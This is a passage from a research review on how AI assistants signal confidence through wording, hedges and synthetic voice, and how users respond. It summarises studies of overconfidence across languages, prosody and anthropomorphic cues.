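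Three people per language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers sorted them into weak, moderate and strong. "It might be" counted as weak, "It is most likely" as moderate and "I am confident that it is" as strong. For the Llama models, classifiers trained on these ratings sorted the phrases and matched the human label about 78 per cent of the time.

Averaged across the languages, the overconfidence rate was about 15 per cent for GPT-4o, 39 per cent for the larger Llama model and 49 per cent for the smaller one. Every model had its lowest rate in English. GPT-4o's rate was 11 per cent in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin.

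A high overconfidence rate can mean that a model uses strengtheners indiscriminately, or only that it gets many questions wrong. Comparing the rate with the model's overall error rate helps separate these explanations. Rathi and colleagues measured overall accuracy in a separate run on the same exam, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model and language | All answers: share wrong | Answers with strengtheners: share wrong |
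|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 19% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, Mandarin | 24% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, English | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 41% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 77% | 77% |

GPT-4o's strengtheners gave users some information about accuracy, since its strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers in general, but the Llama models' strengtheners gave almost none. In an extreme case, the smaller Llama model did no better in German than random guessing, which would be wrong 75 per cent of the time with four options per question, yet it worded some answers as certain. Much of the difference between languages in the Llama results therefore reflects the models' limited knowledge, which their wording did not reveal.

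The English figures for GPT-4o can be turned into a number of misled users. Let *N* be the number of answers, *s* the share with strengtheners, *e* the overconfidence rate and *r* the share of strongly worded answers that people rely on. Then

wrong answers accepted = *N* × *s* × *e* × *r*

In English, 42 per cent of GPT-4o's answers had strengtheners, or 420 in every 1,000. If 11 per cent of those 420 are wrong, about 46 wrong answers would sound certain. Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on English strengtheners 66 per cent of the time. At that rate, users would accept about 30 of the 46 wrong answers. At the reliance rate of nearly 90 per cent among Marvin's players, they would accept about 41.

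The prompts asked for the markers, so these rates don't reflect ordinary use. Even with ten examples to copy, GPT-4o produced a marker in only 29 per cent of its English attempts. Rathi and colleagues left out the other attempts, so all 1,000 answers in the calculation contain a marker. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 292 would have a marker and 123 a strengthener, and only about 14 would be both strongly worded and wrong. That number would presumably be lower still if the prompts didn't ask for markers.

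This calculation understates the problem because it counts only the wrong answers that contain a strengthener like "definitely", which are a fraction of the wrong answers that sound sure. Most of the remaining answers were presumably plain statements, and people rely on those at least as much as on answers with strengtheners.

Multiplying by *r* also assumes that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. This was unavoidable in the experiment because participants saw the opening of a reply but not the answer. Someone who knew the subject would reject more of the 46.

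### Measurements on newer models

All three models date from 2024, and a more accurate model would probably have a lower overconfidence rate even if it used "definitely" just as often. Liu and Cohan (2026) made the closest measurement on recent leading models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, testing 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

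Liu and Cohan's test allowed a model to use "perhaps" in a way no human would, as long as it used the word consistently. To estimate how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers didn't contradict that sentence. They averaged this score over all the sentences containing a given marker, such as "perhaps". If a model's markers mean anything, "it is likely" should have a clearly higher average than "it is possible".

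The markers' averages were close together. Within a set of questions, they typically varied by about 16 per cent of their mean for GPT-5 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini's markers averaged 0.90, for example, most would lie within about 0.07 of that. The models' underlying confidence varied far more, generally across the whole range from 0 to 1.

Many models ranked their markers in a similar order across subjects, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences. A user could learn little from that model's choice of hedge beyond what they could learn from whether it hedged at all.

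These results don't provide a new overconfidence rate. Liu and Cohan asked the models to use a marker when they were uncertain, so the study provides little evidence about strengtheners. They also compared wording with the models' consistency rather than with the truth, so a model that repeated the same mistake every time would count as fully confident, and its confident wording would count as justified.

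Terranova and colleagues did compare wording with correctness, though only on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3.5 family. They converted each answer's wording into a probability using their native speakers' judgments, then calculated the expected calibration error. The basic version of this measure sorts answers into bands by expressed confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

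ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. An error of 0 is perfect. When medium-sized models answered questions without a list of options to choose from, the error for their wording was 0.49, an average gap of 49 percentage points. The models were sometimes too doubtful as well as too sure, so not all of this gap is overconfidence.

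Larger models were better calibrated, which is a reason to expect better results from the much larger models behind the most popular assistants. Neither study gives a figure that could replace the 11 per cent in the worked example.

### The same hedge in two languages

Rathi and colleagues also tested how people respond to markers in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. They excluded Mandarin because the models produced too few weak markers in it. Each person answered 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, again seeing only the opening of the reply. Because the same people responded in both languages, a person's general tendency to trust or doubt would affect both sets of results alike.

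| Language | Reliance on strengtheners | GPT-4o's overconfidence rate | Reliance × overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column estimates how often a user would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The figure is highest for Japanese, at almost 1.6 times the English figure.

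The bilingual participants relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones whenever a reply contained a marker of certainty or uncertainty, even a hedge. GPT-4o also hedged far more in Japanese. Among its answers with a marker, 59 per cent of the Japanese ones were hedged, compared with about 4 per cent of the English ones. The extra hedging may therefore not make Japanese speakers safer.

This is probably because hedging is normal in Japanese. One of GPT-4o's most frequent hedges was "X da to omou", roughly "I think it's X", and linguists have found that Japanese speakers use such phrases routinely. Listeners who often hear "I think" have little reason to take it as a warning. A company that tested its hedges on English speakers and then translated them would overestimate how much they protect Japanese users.

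Terranova and colleagues also found differences between languages, but their results for Japanese seem to conflict with those of Rathi and colleagues. Terranova's Japanese annotators rated strongly worded answers as less confident than speakers of any of the other six languages did, whereas Rathi's bilingual participants relied on strengtheners more in Japanese than in English. Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI appeared to be, while Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would use its answer, and someone can notice that a reply sounds reserved and still be willing to act on it. The phrases and participants also differed, which may explain the conflict instead. In either case, ratings of how confident a phrase sounds are a poor substitute for measuring reliance.

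The annotators who spoke Italian or Hindi gave higher confidence ratings to the most doubtful answers than speakers of the other languages did. If reliance follows the same pattern, strong hedges would be weaker warnings for Italian and Hindi speakers, but Rathi and colleagues didn't test either language.

### What wording does to people's decisions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges under more realistic conditions. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine, and everyone could consult any other source. Half of the AI answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". Hedges appeared on both right and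 wrong answers.

People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement appeared to come from less overreliance, although some participants still followed wrong answers. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant.

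This is the comparison needed for the passport example, between a first-person hedge and an impersonal one. A hedge may be more effective in the first person, but the evidence is limited. One wording had a significant effect and the other did not, which doesn't by itself prove that the two wordings differ.

The benefit also depended on how often the system was wrong. Half of its answers were incorrect, so almost anything that made people more sceptical would have helped them. But if an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and hedges at random, it will mostly hedge on correct answers, and people who take the hedges seriously may end up worse off.

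Using strengtheners with wrong answers can harm users' decisions even after the wording starts to match the accuracy. In another version of the Marvin game, Zhou and colleagues gave participants feedback over 50 rounds. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In one condition, Marvin used a strengthener with five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. For the remaining 30 rounds the wording matched the accuracy, but these players still scored lower than those who had seen no misleading strengtheners. They seem to have kept distrusting strengtheners after the wording had become reliable. Each condition had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

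People also interpret a phrase in light of how the system usually talks. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a similar game to compare an agent that often sounded certain with one that often sounded unsure. Both also used moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's...". Participants relied on these phrases less when they came from the agent that usually sounded certain, presumably because "I believe" was less certain than its usual wording. Reliance was also about 10 per cent higher on questions that involved calculation. Assigning each phrase a fixed level of reliance would therefore be wrong for many conversations.

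The research discussed so far measured whether people accept an answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They also varied the tone from hedged ("might", "possibly") to neutral ("likely") to confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

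Readers reported an error in 69 per cent of the explanations with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16 per cent of the sound explanations.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, multiplying the odds of a report by about 0.6 compared with neutral wording. For example, if 60 out of 100 readers would report an error under neutral wording, about 48 would do so under confident wording. This estimate covers both sound and flawed explanations, so part of the effect may be a general reluctance to criticise confident text rather than a reduced ability to spot mistakes.

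Fewer people reported mistakes when the tone was confident, but the tone had almost no effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system. A company that measured only satisfaction or trust would therefore have concluded that the wording was harmless.

### When people know the subject or can check

The participants in these experiments mostly couldn't judge the answers for themselves. Zhou and colleagues chose capital cities that few people know, as did Rathi and colleagues. Steyvers and colleagues expected most of their participants to lack the expertise for the exam questions, and the results support this. Participants chose the model's answer in 82 per cent of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. People who can't judge an answer have little to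 rely on except its wording, so the experiments probably show close to the largest effect that wording can have.

In Park and colleagues' study, the AI's tone barely changed readers' agreement with its verdict on whether a piece of behaviour was acceptable. This may be because most adults already have opinions on such questions. The result may not apply to factual questions, since having a moral opinion isn't the same as knowing the facts. The confident tone also still made these readers less critical of the AI's reasoning.

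Wording can affect people's judgment even when they are able to check an answer. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could look up anything they liked, but first-person hedges still changed how often they agreed with the system. One reason may be that wording influences whether people bother to check. A traveller can look up the rules on passport cards in a minute, but may see no reason to if the answer sounds certain.

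Two experiments from 2026 found small or no effects, although neither isolated the effect of wording. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low, a statistically significant difference. People's confidence did not depend on whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation.

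*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays that showed a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Average confidence in the model's responses was between 3.4 and 3.6 on a five-point scale, with no significant differences between conditions. The paper suggests this was because every condition gave largely the same information. If so, the result shows that a display's format matters little, but it does not show whether people respond to the uncertainty reported.

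The best evidence from everyday use comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with assistants. In about three quarters of them, the assistant had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked and the user's next message engaged with it. A language model classified each of these messages as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, "What is your source?") or challenging it as wrong. Users checked or challenged the answer 29 per cent of the time.

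Wording was only weakly associated with what users did next. After allowing for the topic, the length of the answer, the model and the stage of the conversation, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10 per cent higher when answers were hedged. If users normally checked 12 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check about 13 when the answers were hedged. Confident wording had no clear association with checking, but the ratio of challenging to accepting was 8 per cent higher when answers were worded confidently. If confident wording generally discouraged users from challenging answers, one would expect fewer challenges.

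These figures don't establish how much wording matters, because nobody assigned the wording at random. Assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, which people would check anyway, and some users may challenge a confident answer because they already know it's wrong. The analysis also relies on each user's next message, so it misses the people who matter most for overreliance, those who believe a confident answer and close the window. Users who check the answer on another website and then carry on chatting are counted as having accepted it.

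Biswas and Lin also found that about 32 per cent of the assistants' answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the apparent appeals were misidentified, which would reduce the 32 per cent to roughly 21. The records may also have lost some links that users saw. Even so, a phrase such as "according to the official notice" often came without a link. Such a phrase makes an answer sound as though someone has already checked it, and a user who wants to confirm that has to find the notice first.

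## Can tone of voice signal confidence, and do listeners act on it?

When an assistant speaks its answer, people can judge how sure it is from the delivery as well as the words. Experiments show that hesitations, speed and pitch change how confident a synthetic voice sounds, even when the words stay almost the same. There is much less evidence that a confident-sounding voice changes what people do with the answer. A synthetic voice can also sound sure or unsure for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

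### How people hear doubt in a human voice

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, recorded people answering general-knowledge questions and asked them how strongly they felt that they knew each answer. Other people listened to the recordings and rated how well the speaker seemed to know the answer, giving lower ratings when it came after a long delay or ended with a rising pitch. The researchers then edited the recordings to make the delay either one or five seconds. Listeners gave higher ratings after the shorter delay, and an "um" or "uh" during the delay lowered their ratings more than silence did.

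When the speaker failed to answer, hesitation had the opposite effect. Listeners thought someone who paused for a long time before giving up was more likely to know the answer than someone who gave up at once. They seem to have taken the pause as a sign that the speaker was searching their memory, which made an answer less convincing but suggested that a person who said "I can't remember" might still know it.

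Slow speech, a rising pitch and a quiet voice often occur together, so it's hard to tell from ordinary recordings which of them listeners use. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, separated these cues by randomly varying the pitch, loudness and duration within recordings of invented words, which have no meaning that could influence listeners. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of these recordings and chose the one in each pair that sounded more certain. In another session, a week apart, they heard the pairs again and chose the one that sounded more dishonest. The differences between the chosen and rejected recordings showed how listeners expect a speaker who is certain or honest to sound.

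The two patterns were almost the same. A word sounded more certain and more honest if its pitch fell towards the end and it was louder near the beginning. Faster speech also sounded more certain and perhaps more honest, though the result for honesty narrowly missed statistical significance. Average pitch had no reliable effect. Participants' choices in the two sessions agreed 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That is fairly close to the expected maximum, because people who heard the same pair twice within a session made the same choice only 66 to 70 per cent of the time. If the result extends to synthetic speech, an assistant that sounds sure of an answer will also tend to sound honest.

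Context can weaken the link with honesty. In a follow-up experiment, Goupil and colleagues gave new listeners words with these patterns. One group believed the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty, and judged how sure they were. Another believed the speakers were playing poker, and judged whether they were bluffing. The poker story made listeners' interpretations vary much more from person to person, presumably because a good bluffer sounds sure on purpose.

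Listeners have some reason to pay attention to tone, since human voices contain information about accuracy. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, tested 40 people who were alone, with no audience. An invented word flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds, and the participant said aloud which of two words it had been, then rated their own confidence. Using only the sound of the replies, a computer could tell right answers from wrong ones with up to 60 per cent accuracy. The signal was weak, but it reflected accuracy beyond what the participants' confidence ratings captured, so they weren't fully aware of it.

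As with wording, people may depend on tone most when they don't know the subject. *Acoustic correlates of female confidence*, a study of women speakers, found that listeners used vocal cues to confidence more accurately when they lacked relevant knowledge. They judged the speaker's confidence less accurately when what they heard conflicted with what they knew.

### How a synthetic voice gets its tone

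Developers can produce the same cues in synthetic speech. The simplest is the filled pause, which they can type as "uh". For finer control, they can use Speech Synthesis Markup Language, whose tags change the pitch, speed, volume and pauses of chosen words. *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) used these tags in spoken weather forecasts to slow hedges such as "could potentially" to 65 per cent of normal speed and lower their pitch by 5 per cent.

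Newer systems also accept instructions in plain English. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had 22 voices from Google and OpenAI read the same 105-word script, either "politely and formally" or "casually and informally". Every voice took longer on average in the polite style, a difference that was statistically significant for all 11 Google voices and 8 of the 11 from OpenAI. Google's "Charon" voice took about 33 seconds in the casual style and 48 in the polite one. The instructions didn't mention speed, so the systems had apparently learned the link between politeness and slower speech from human recordings.

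Rabin and colleagues didn't ask anyone how confident the voices sounded. But if slower speech sounds less sure, as other experiments suggest, a company that asks for a polite voice may unintentionally get one that sounds less confident. Asking for a lively voice could have the opposite effect.

The most direct evidence on synthetic speech comes from Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation?* They trained a synthesiser on an Irish man's unscripted speech, which gave it natural-sounding hesitations, and added controls for average pitch and speed. They wrote eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", and synthesised each with no filled pause, with "uh" at the beginning, and with "uh" in the middle. They produced each version at every combination of three pitches and three speeds, making 216 recordings. Thirty-five people rated every recording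 on a sliding scale from "very hesitant" to "very confident", and the analysis used ratings from 34 of them.

Filled pauses, such as "uh", had the largest effect. Sentences sounded most confident without one and least confident with one in the middle. Lower pitch and faster speech each made the voice sound more confident, and the effects largely added up. Fast, low-pitched speech with no filled pause got the highest ratings, and slow, high-pitched speech with an "uh" in the middle got the lowest. Among the exceptions, the difference between low and medium pitch mattered only in sentences without a filled pause, perhaps because an "uh" is noticeable enough to mask smaller differences.

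The ranking of the three cues depends partly on how much the researchers changed each one. Their fast speech was only about 19 per cent faster than their slow speech, so a bigger change in speed might have had a bigger effect.

Studies of vocal confidence agree on some cues more than others. Xiaoming Jiang, a psychologist then at McGill University, described one such study in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Six actors and public speakers recorded statements in confident, fairly confident, unconfident and neutral voices, and 60 people rated the recordings.

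| Cue | What sounds more confident | Agreement between studies |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an answer | A short delay | Brennan and Williams found this for answers, but the reverse when the speaker gave none |
| Filled pauses | None | Brennan and Williams and Kirkland and colleagues agree |
| Pitch at the end | Falling | Brennan and Williams and Goupil and colleagues agree; Jiang reports flatter intonation |
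| Speed | Faster | Goupil and colleagues, Kirkland and colleagues and Jiang agree |
| Average pitch | Possibly lower | Kirkland and colleagues and Jiang found an effect; Goupil and colleagues found none |
| Loudness | Unclear | Goupil and colleagues found that a louder start sounded more certain; Jiang's confident speakers were quieter |

The disagreement about average pitch may come from the synthesiser. Kirkland and colleagues didn't control the pitch at the end of a sentence, and they note that their system may sometimes have added a rise there, which raised the average. Listeners could then have been responding to the rise, which other studies also associate with doubt.

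Raters heard the actors' neutral voices as more confident than the voices meant to sound fairly confident. The average confidence ratings were 2.3 for the unconfident voices, 3.5 for the fairly confident ones, 4.0 for the neutral ones and 4.5 for the confident ones. Similarly, a plain written statement sounds sure without a word like "definitely". If synthetic voices have the same effect, an assistant would sound confident just by reading everything out smoothly, even without an especially assertive voice.

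### Does a hesitant assistant seem less competent?

Sounding unsure can also make a speaker seem less able. Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023) studied disfluent speech, which contains hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections, in *Pardon my disfluency*. Twenty people listened to 30- to 40-second clips of synthetic speech in which a speaker gave a science lecture or explained an outdoor skill, such as building a shelter. Each clip had four or eight repeated words, as in "we'll we'll discuss", with or without an "um" between the repetitions. Listeners rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

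Speakers who made eight repetitions seemed less confident and less competent than those who made four. Repeating a word that people often repeat in conversation, such as "the", did less harm than repeating one they rarely repeat, such as "between". Adding "um" lowered confidence ratings and made people less willing to rely on the speaker to teach them something new, but it didn't significantly affect their general impression of the speaker's competence.

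The effect on sincerity is less clear. According to the paper's summary, listeners judged disfluent speech less sincere, but in the detailed results they rated one of the two versions with eight repetitions more sincere than the version with four. The study therefore doesn't establish that hesitation makes a synthetic speaker seem insincere.

A second experiment, with 32 people, showed that an excuse can prevent much of the drop in perceived competence caused by hesitant speech. Half of the participants heard clips in which the speaker also apologised for being anxious. Without the apology, the average competence rating fell from 5.7 for fluent speech to 3.4 for speech with eight repetitions of the unusual kind. With the apology, it fell from 5.1 to 4.8, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Listeners seem to have accepted anxiety as an explanation even though the voice was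 synthetic. A company could exploit this by giving an assistant a charming excuse for its hesitations, which would make users less likely to take them as a warning.

Hesitation may stop counting against an assistant once people work with it. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people in Ireland play a game with a synthetic partner. The two took turns naming a picture on a grid and picking out the one the other had named. The partner spoke fluently to some participants and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for others. Participants rated the partner's competence and dependability before and after the game, and the analysis of these ratings covered 56 people.

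The two groups gave similar ratings at the start. By the end, the fluent partner's rating had fallen, while the disfluent partner's had hardly changed. This seems to contradict the lecture-clip results, but listeners may expect a lecturer to have prepared, whereas a short pause before describing a picture is normal. The players weren't told whether their choices were right, so their ratings don't show which partner they would have trusted after seeing it make mistakes.

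### Cautious words in an assured voice

A voice can sound confident even when it reads out a hedge, such as "I think you can fly to Canada with a U.S. passport card". This is a particular risk when a company trains its model to hedge but doesn't adjust the voice to match.

In the 2022 experiment by Kirkland and colleagues, every sentence began with "I think", but listeners' ratings of confidence still changed with the voice. A hedge evidently doesn't determine how sure a spoken answer sounds. The experiment can't show whether the voice outweighs the words, since it had no sentences without a hedge.

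Jiang and Marc Pell recorded listeners' brain activity when a speaker's words and tone of voice conflicted. In some recordings, "Maybe" came before a statement in a confident voice, and in others, "I'm confident" came before one in an unconfident voice. The two conflicts produced different brain responses. Jiang interprets the response to "I'm confident" with an unconfident voice as an effort to resolve a contradiction, and the response to "Maybe" with a confident voice as a delayed attempt to work out the speaker's hidden intention.

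If that interpretation is right, people notice when a cautious phrase is spoken in a confident voice. But Jiang's account describes how the brain processed the conflict, not how much listeners believed the statement. They might have taken "maybe" as politeness and trusted the voice, or suspected that the speaker was hiding something. Listeners who assume that an assistant has no hidden intentions might not look for any.

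### From sounding confident to changing decisions

There is good evidence that human speakers who sound confident often persuade their listeners. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, asked 24 people to read the same product review aloud twice, once normally and once in a way meant to convince a listener to buy the product. Other people heard one of the recordings and said how likely they would be to buy the product. Some of them also read a statement suggesting that the manufacturer had paid the speaker.

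Across four experiments, speakers who read aloud to persuade changed listeners' attitudes and choices, even when listeners noticed the attempt. These speakers tended to talk more loudly and vary their volume, which made them seem more confident without making them seem less sincere. Listeners took the confident voice as a sign that the speaker believed more strongly in what they said. It is unclear whether this would work for an assistant, since people may not think it has beliefs.

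Stokes and colleagues measured decisions rather than impressions, using synthetic voices. Their 218 participants had an imaginary budget of $12,000 and decided on 12 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000. If *p* is the probability of freezing, salting is the better choice when

$3,000 × *p* > $1,000

or when *p* is above one third. Participants saw the forecast as a chart, read it in a paragraph or heard the same paragraph in one of six voices. The people who read or heard it also saw the shape of the chart, but without the temperature scale.

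People who heard the forecast made risky decisions (leaving the roads unsalted when freezing was likely) more often than people who read the same words. They also made more overcautious decisions. They were still more confident in their decisions, averaging 85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100, but they didn't rate the forecast as significantly more trustworthy.

Tone of voice probably wasn't responsible for the riskier decisions. Decisions didn't differ significantly between the six voices, and the voices' gender, pitch and speed had no measurable effect on them. Higher-pitched voices made people slightly more confident in their decisions, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A simpler explanation is that speech is hard to remember. The forecast contained several numbers, participants usually played it only once, and few wrote anything down. All six voices also slowed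 down for the hedges, so the experiment didn't compare a confident delivery with an unsure one.

Shopping is another setting where companies have an interest in a persuasive voice. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* (2024), Pias, Huang and colleagues asked 335 people to imagine using a voice assistant to check product reviews. The assistant read good reviews in a cheerful or neutral tone and bad reviews in a gloomy or neutral one. Participants rated how persuasive the voice was and how likely they were to buy each product.

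Cheerful and neutral voices were about equally persuasive for good reviews. For bad reviews, the neutral voice was more persuasive than the gloomy one and put people off the product more. Middle-aged male voices and younger female voices were both somewhat more persuasive than middle-aged female voices. Some participants said the middle-aged men sounded confident and knowledgeable, which suggests that a voice's apparent age and gender can also imply expertise. An enthusiastic voice could backfire, and one participant suspected it of "selling something".

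The tones in this study expressed emotion rather than certainty, and a voice can sound cheerful and unsure at the same time. Participants also didn't buy anything in the study. Those who found a voice persuasive reported stronger effects on their purchases, but both measures were the participants' own opinions.

A master's thesis at Delft University of Technology came closer to testing this question because it varied voice and wording separately. *How Emotional Expressiveness Affects Trust Formation in a Conversational Decision Support System* (Zhang, 2023) tested an assistant that helped people find a house that met a list of requirements. The assistant used either plain words or emotional ones such as "incredible", and spoke with either a normal or a wider range of pitch. Two other versions used only text. Among 151 participants, neither wording nor voice significantly affected trust, and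 trust didn't differ significantly between speech and text.

That result is weak evidence that the voice doesn't matter. Each of the six versions of the assistant had only about 25 users, too few to detect a modest effect. Like the shopping study, the thesis varied emotion rather than confidence. To test the passport answer with the same design, researchers could have an assured voice and a hesitant voice each read it with and without "I think", then count how many people would leave their passport book at home.

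People may also pay less attention to the voice once they can see how well an assistant performs. Stokes and colleagues cite an earlier economic game in which different voices had no significant effect on how much people invested, and players responded to what their partner did. Someone who asks an assistant a single question about passport cards has no past performance to judge it by.

### When the voice has no connection to accuracy

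Like confident wording, a confident voice is useful only if it's more common with right answers than with wrong ones. The rule for updating a probability makes this exact:

P(right | assured) / P(wrong | assured) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(assured | right) / P(assured | wrong)]

Suppose that an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time and sounds equally assured whether it's right or wrong. Its tone doesn't change the probability that an answer is right, which stays at 80 per cent. A listener who takes the assured tone as a sign that the answer is 95 per cent certain will be too confident by 15 percentage points.

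Suppose the assistant sounds assured in 60 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Its tone would then be roughly as informative as the human voices that Goupil and Aucouturier recorded. When it sounds assured, the odds that its answer is right rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. When it sounds unsure, the probability falls to about 73 per cent. Even this weak link between tone and accuracy would give listeners some idea of which answers to check.

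Many voice assistants have no direct way to match their tone of voice to the accuracy of an answer. A language model writes the answer, and a separate synthesiser reads it out. The synthesiser that Kirkland and colleagues built, for example, takes text, pitch and speed as inputs, but not the probability that the text is true. In such a system the voice can reflect accuracy only through the words. Slowing the speech for hedges, as Stokes and colleagues did, makes the voice match the wording, but if the model hedges in the wrong places, the voice will hesitate there too.

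Synthetic speech can contain filled pauses such as "um" even when the system is not uncertain. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty, a state of the speaker, from disfluencies, which are observable events. In people the two often occur together, because searching for an answer interrupts speech. Jacka and colleagues note that earlier researchers added hesitations to synthetic speech to make it more natural and engaging, and to manage turn-taking. Listeners who have learned from other people that "um" means doubt would then hear doubt about some answers at random. The delay before a reply is also an unreliable sign of doubt, since it may depend on a slow internet connection.

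Speech-to-speech models, which produce audio without a separate synthesiser, might do better. They learn from recordings of people, so they could pick up the link between doubt and a hesitant voice, as the voices Rabin and colleagues tested had picked up the link between politeness and slow speech. But the hesitations in those recordings reflect what the human speakers didn't know. A model that imitated them might hesitate over a question that it can answer but people find difficult, and sound assured when making a mistake that no person would make.

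Researchers could test a speech-to-speech model much as Goupil and Aucouturier tested people. They would ask it thousands of questions with known answers and check whether the pitch, speed, loudness and pauses of its replies differ between right and wrong answers. They would also need to compare replies with the same wording, to see whether the voice adds any information to the words. Even if it does, listeners would have to recognise the model's hesitation as doubt for the signal to be useful to them.

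## Does a human-like manner make people trust an assistant too much?

Features such as a voice, the word "I", expressions of sympathy and small talk can make an assistant seem like a person. In experiments, such cues usually make an assistant seem warmer or more human, but their effect on trust is small or inconsistent. People can still form false beliefs about an assistant, for example that it cares about them or can do what it promises, and some of these beliefs have done serious harm.

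### Why people treat machines as people

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for keywords in what a user typed and reworked the user's own words into a reply. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", it answered "Your boyfriend made you come here?" Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few lines with it. The tendency to see understanding in such replies is now called the ELIZA effect, and it can occur even when people know they are using a program, as the secretary did.

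In their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University described their research on social responses to ordinary computers. In one experiment, people used a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different one, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues note in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) that people have also applied gender stereotypes to computers. The usual explanation is that people follow social habits automatically, without believing that the computer has feelings. However, being polite to a computer is different from relying on what it says.

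### The cues in an assistant's language

DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, collected 395 exchanges from news articles, research papers and social media. In each case, somebody had described the system as human-like or the exchange as harmful. They identified 19 types of expression that can make text seem human, and they suggest looking for signs of inner states, a social position, a physical existence, autonomy, and skill at communicating. The table gives examples of the most familiar cues.

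| Cue | Example from a real system | Type in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | "I'm Pi" | Self-awareness and identity |
| Claimed feelings | "I can feel happy, sad, angry" | Emotions |
| Claimed memory | "I will remember this conversation" | Intelligence |
| Claimed physical experience | "really a pleasure to experience" (about incense) | Embodiment |
| Empathy | "I'm sorry to hear that you're feeling sad" | Emotions |
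| Friendship | "I'm here to be a supportive friend" | Relationships |
| Small talk | "Whatcha up to?" | Deliberate language manipulation |

ELIZA's reply about the boyfriend belongs to another type, reciprocation, which covers mirroring a user's words or feelings.

The list also includes some phrases that companies might use to make an assistant seem less human. An assistant that says "I'm just a language model!" is denying that it is a person, but the phrase also suggests a speaker who can reflect on what it is. Similarly, DeVrio and colleagues point out that a hedge such as "not quite sure" may warn users about a possible error while suggesting that the system is a good judge of its own limits.

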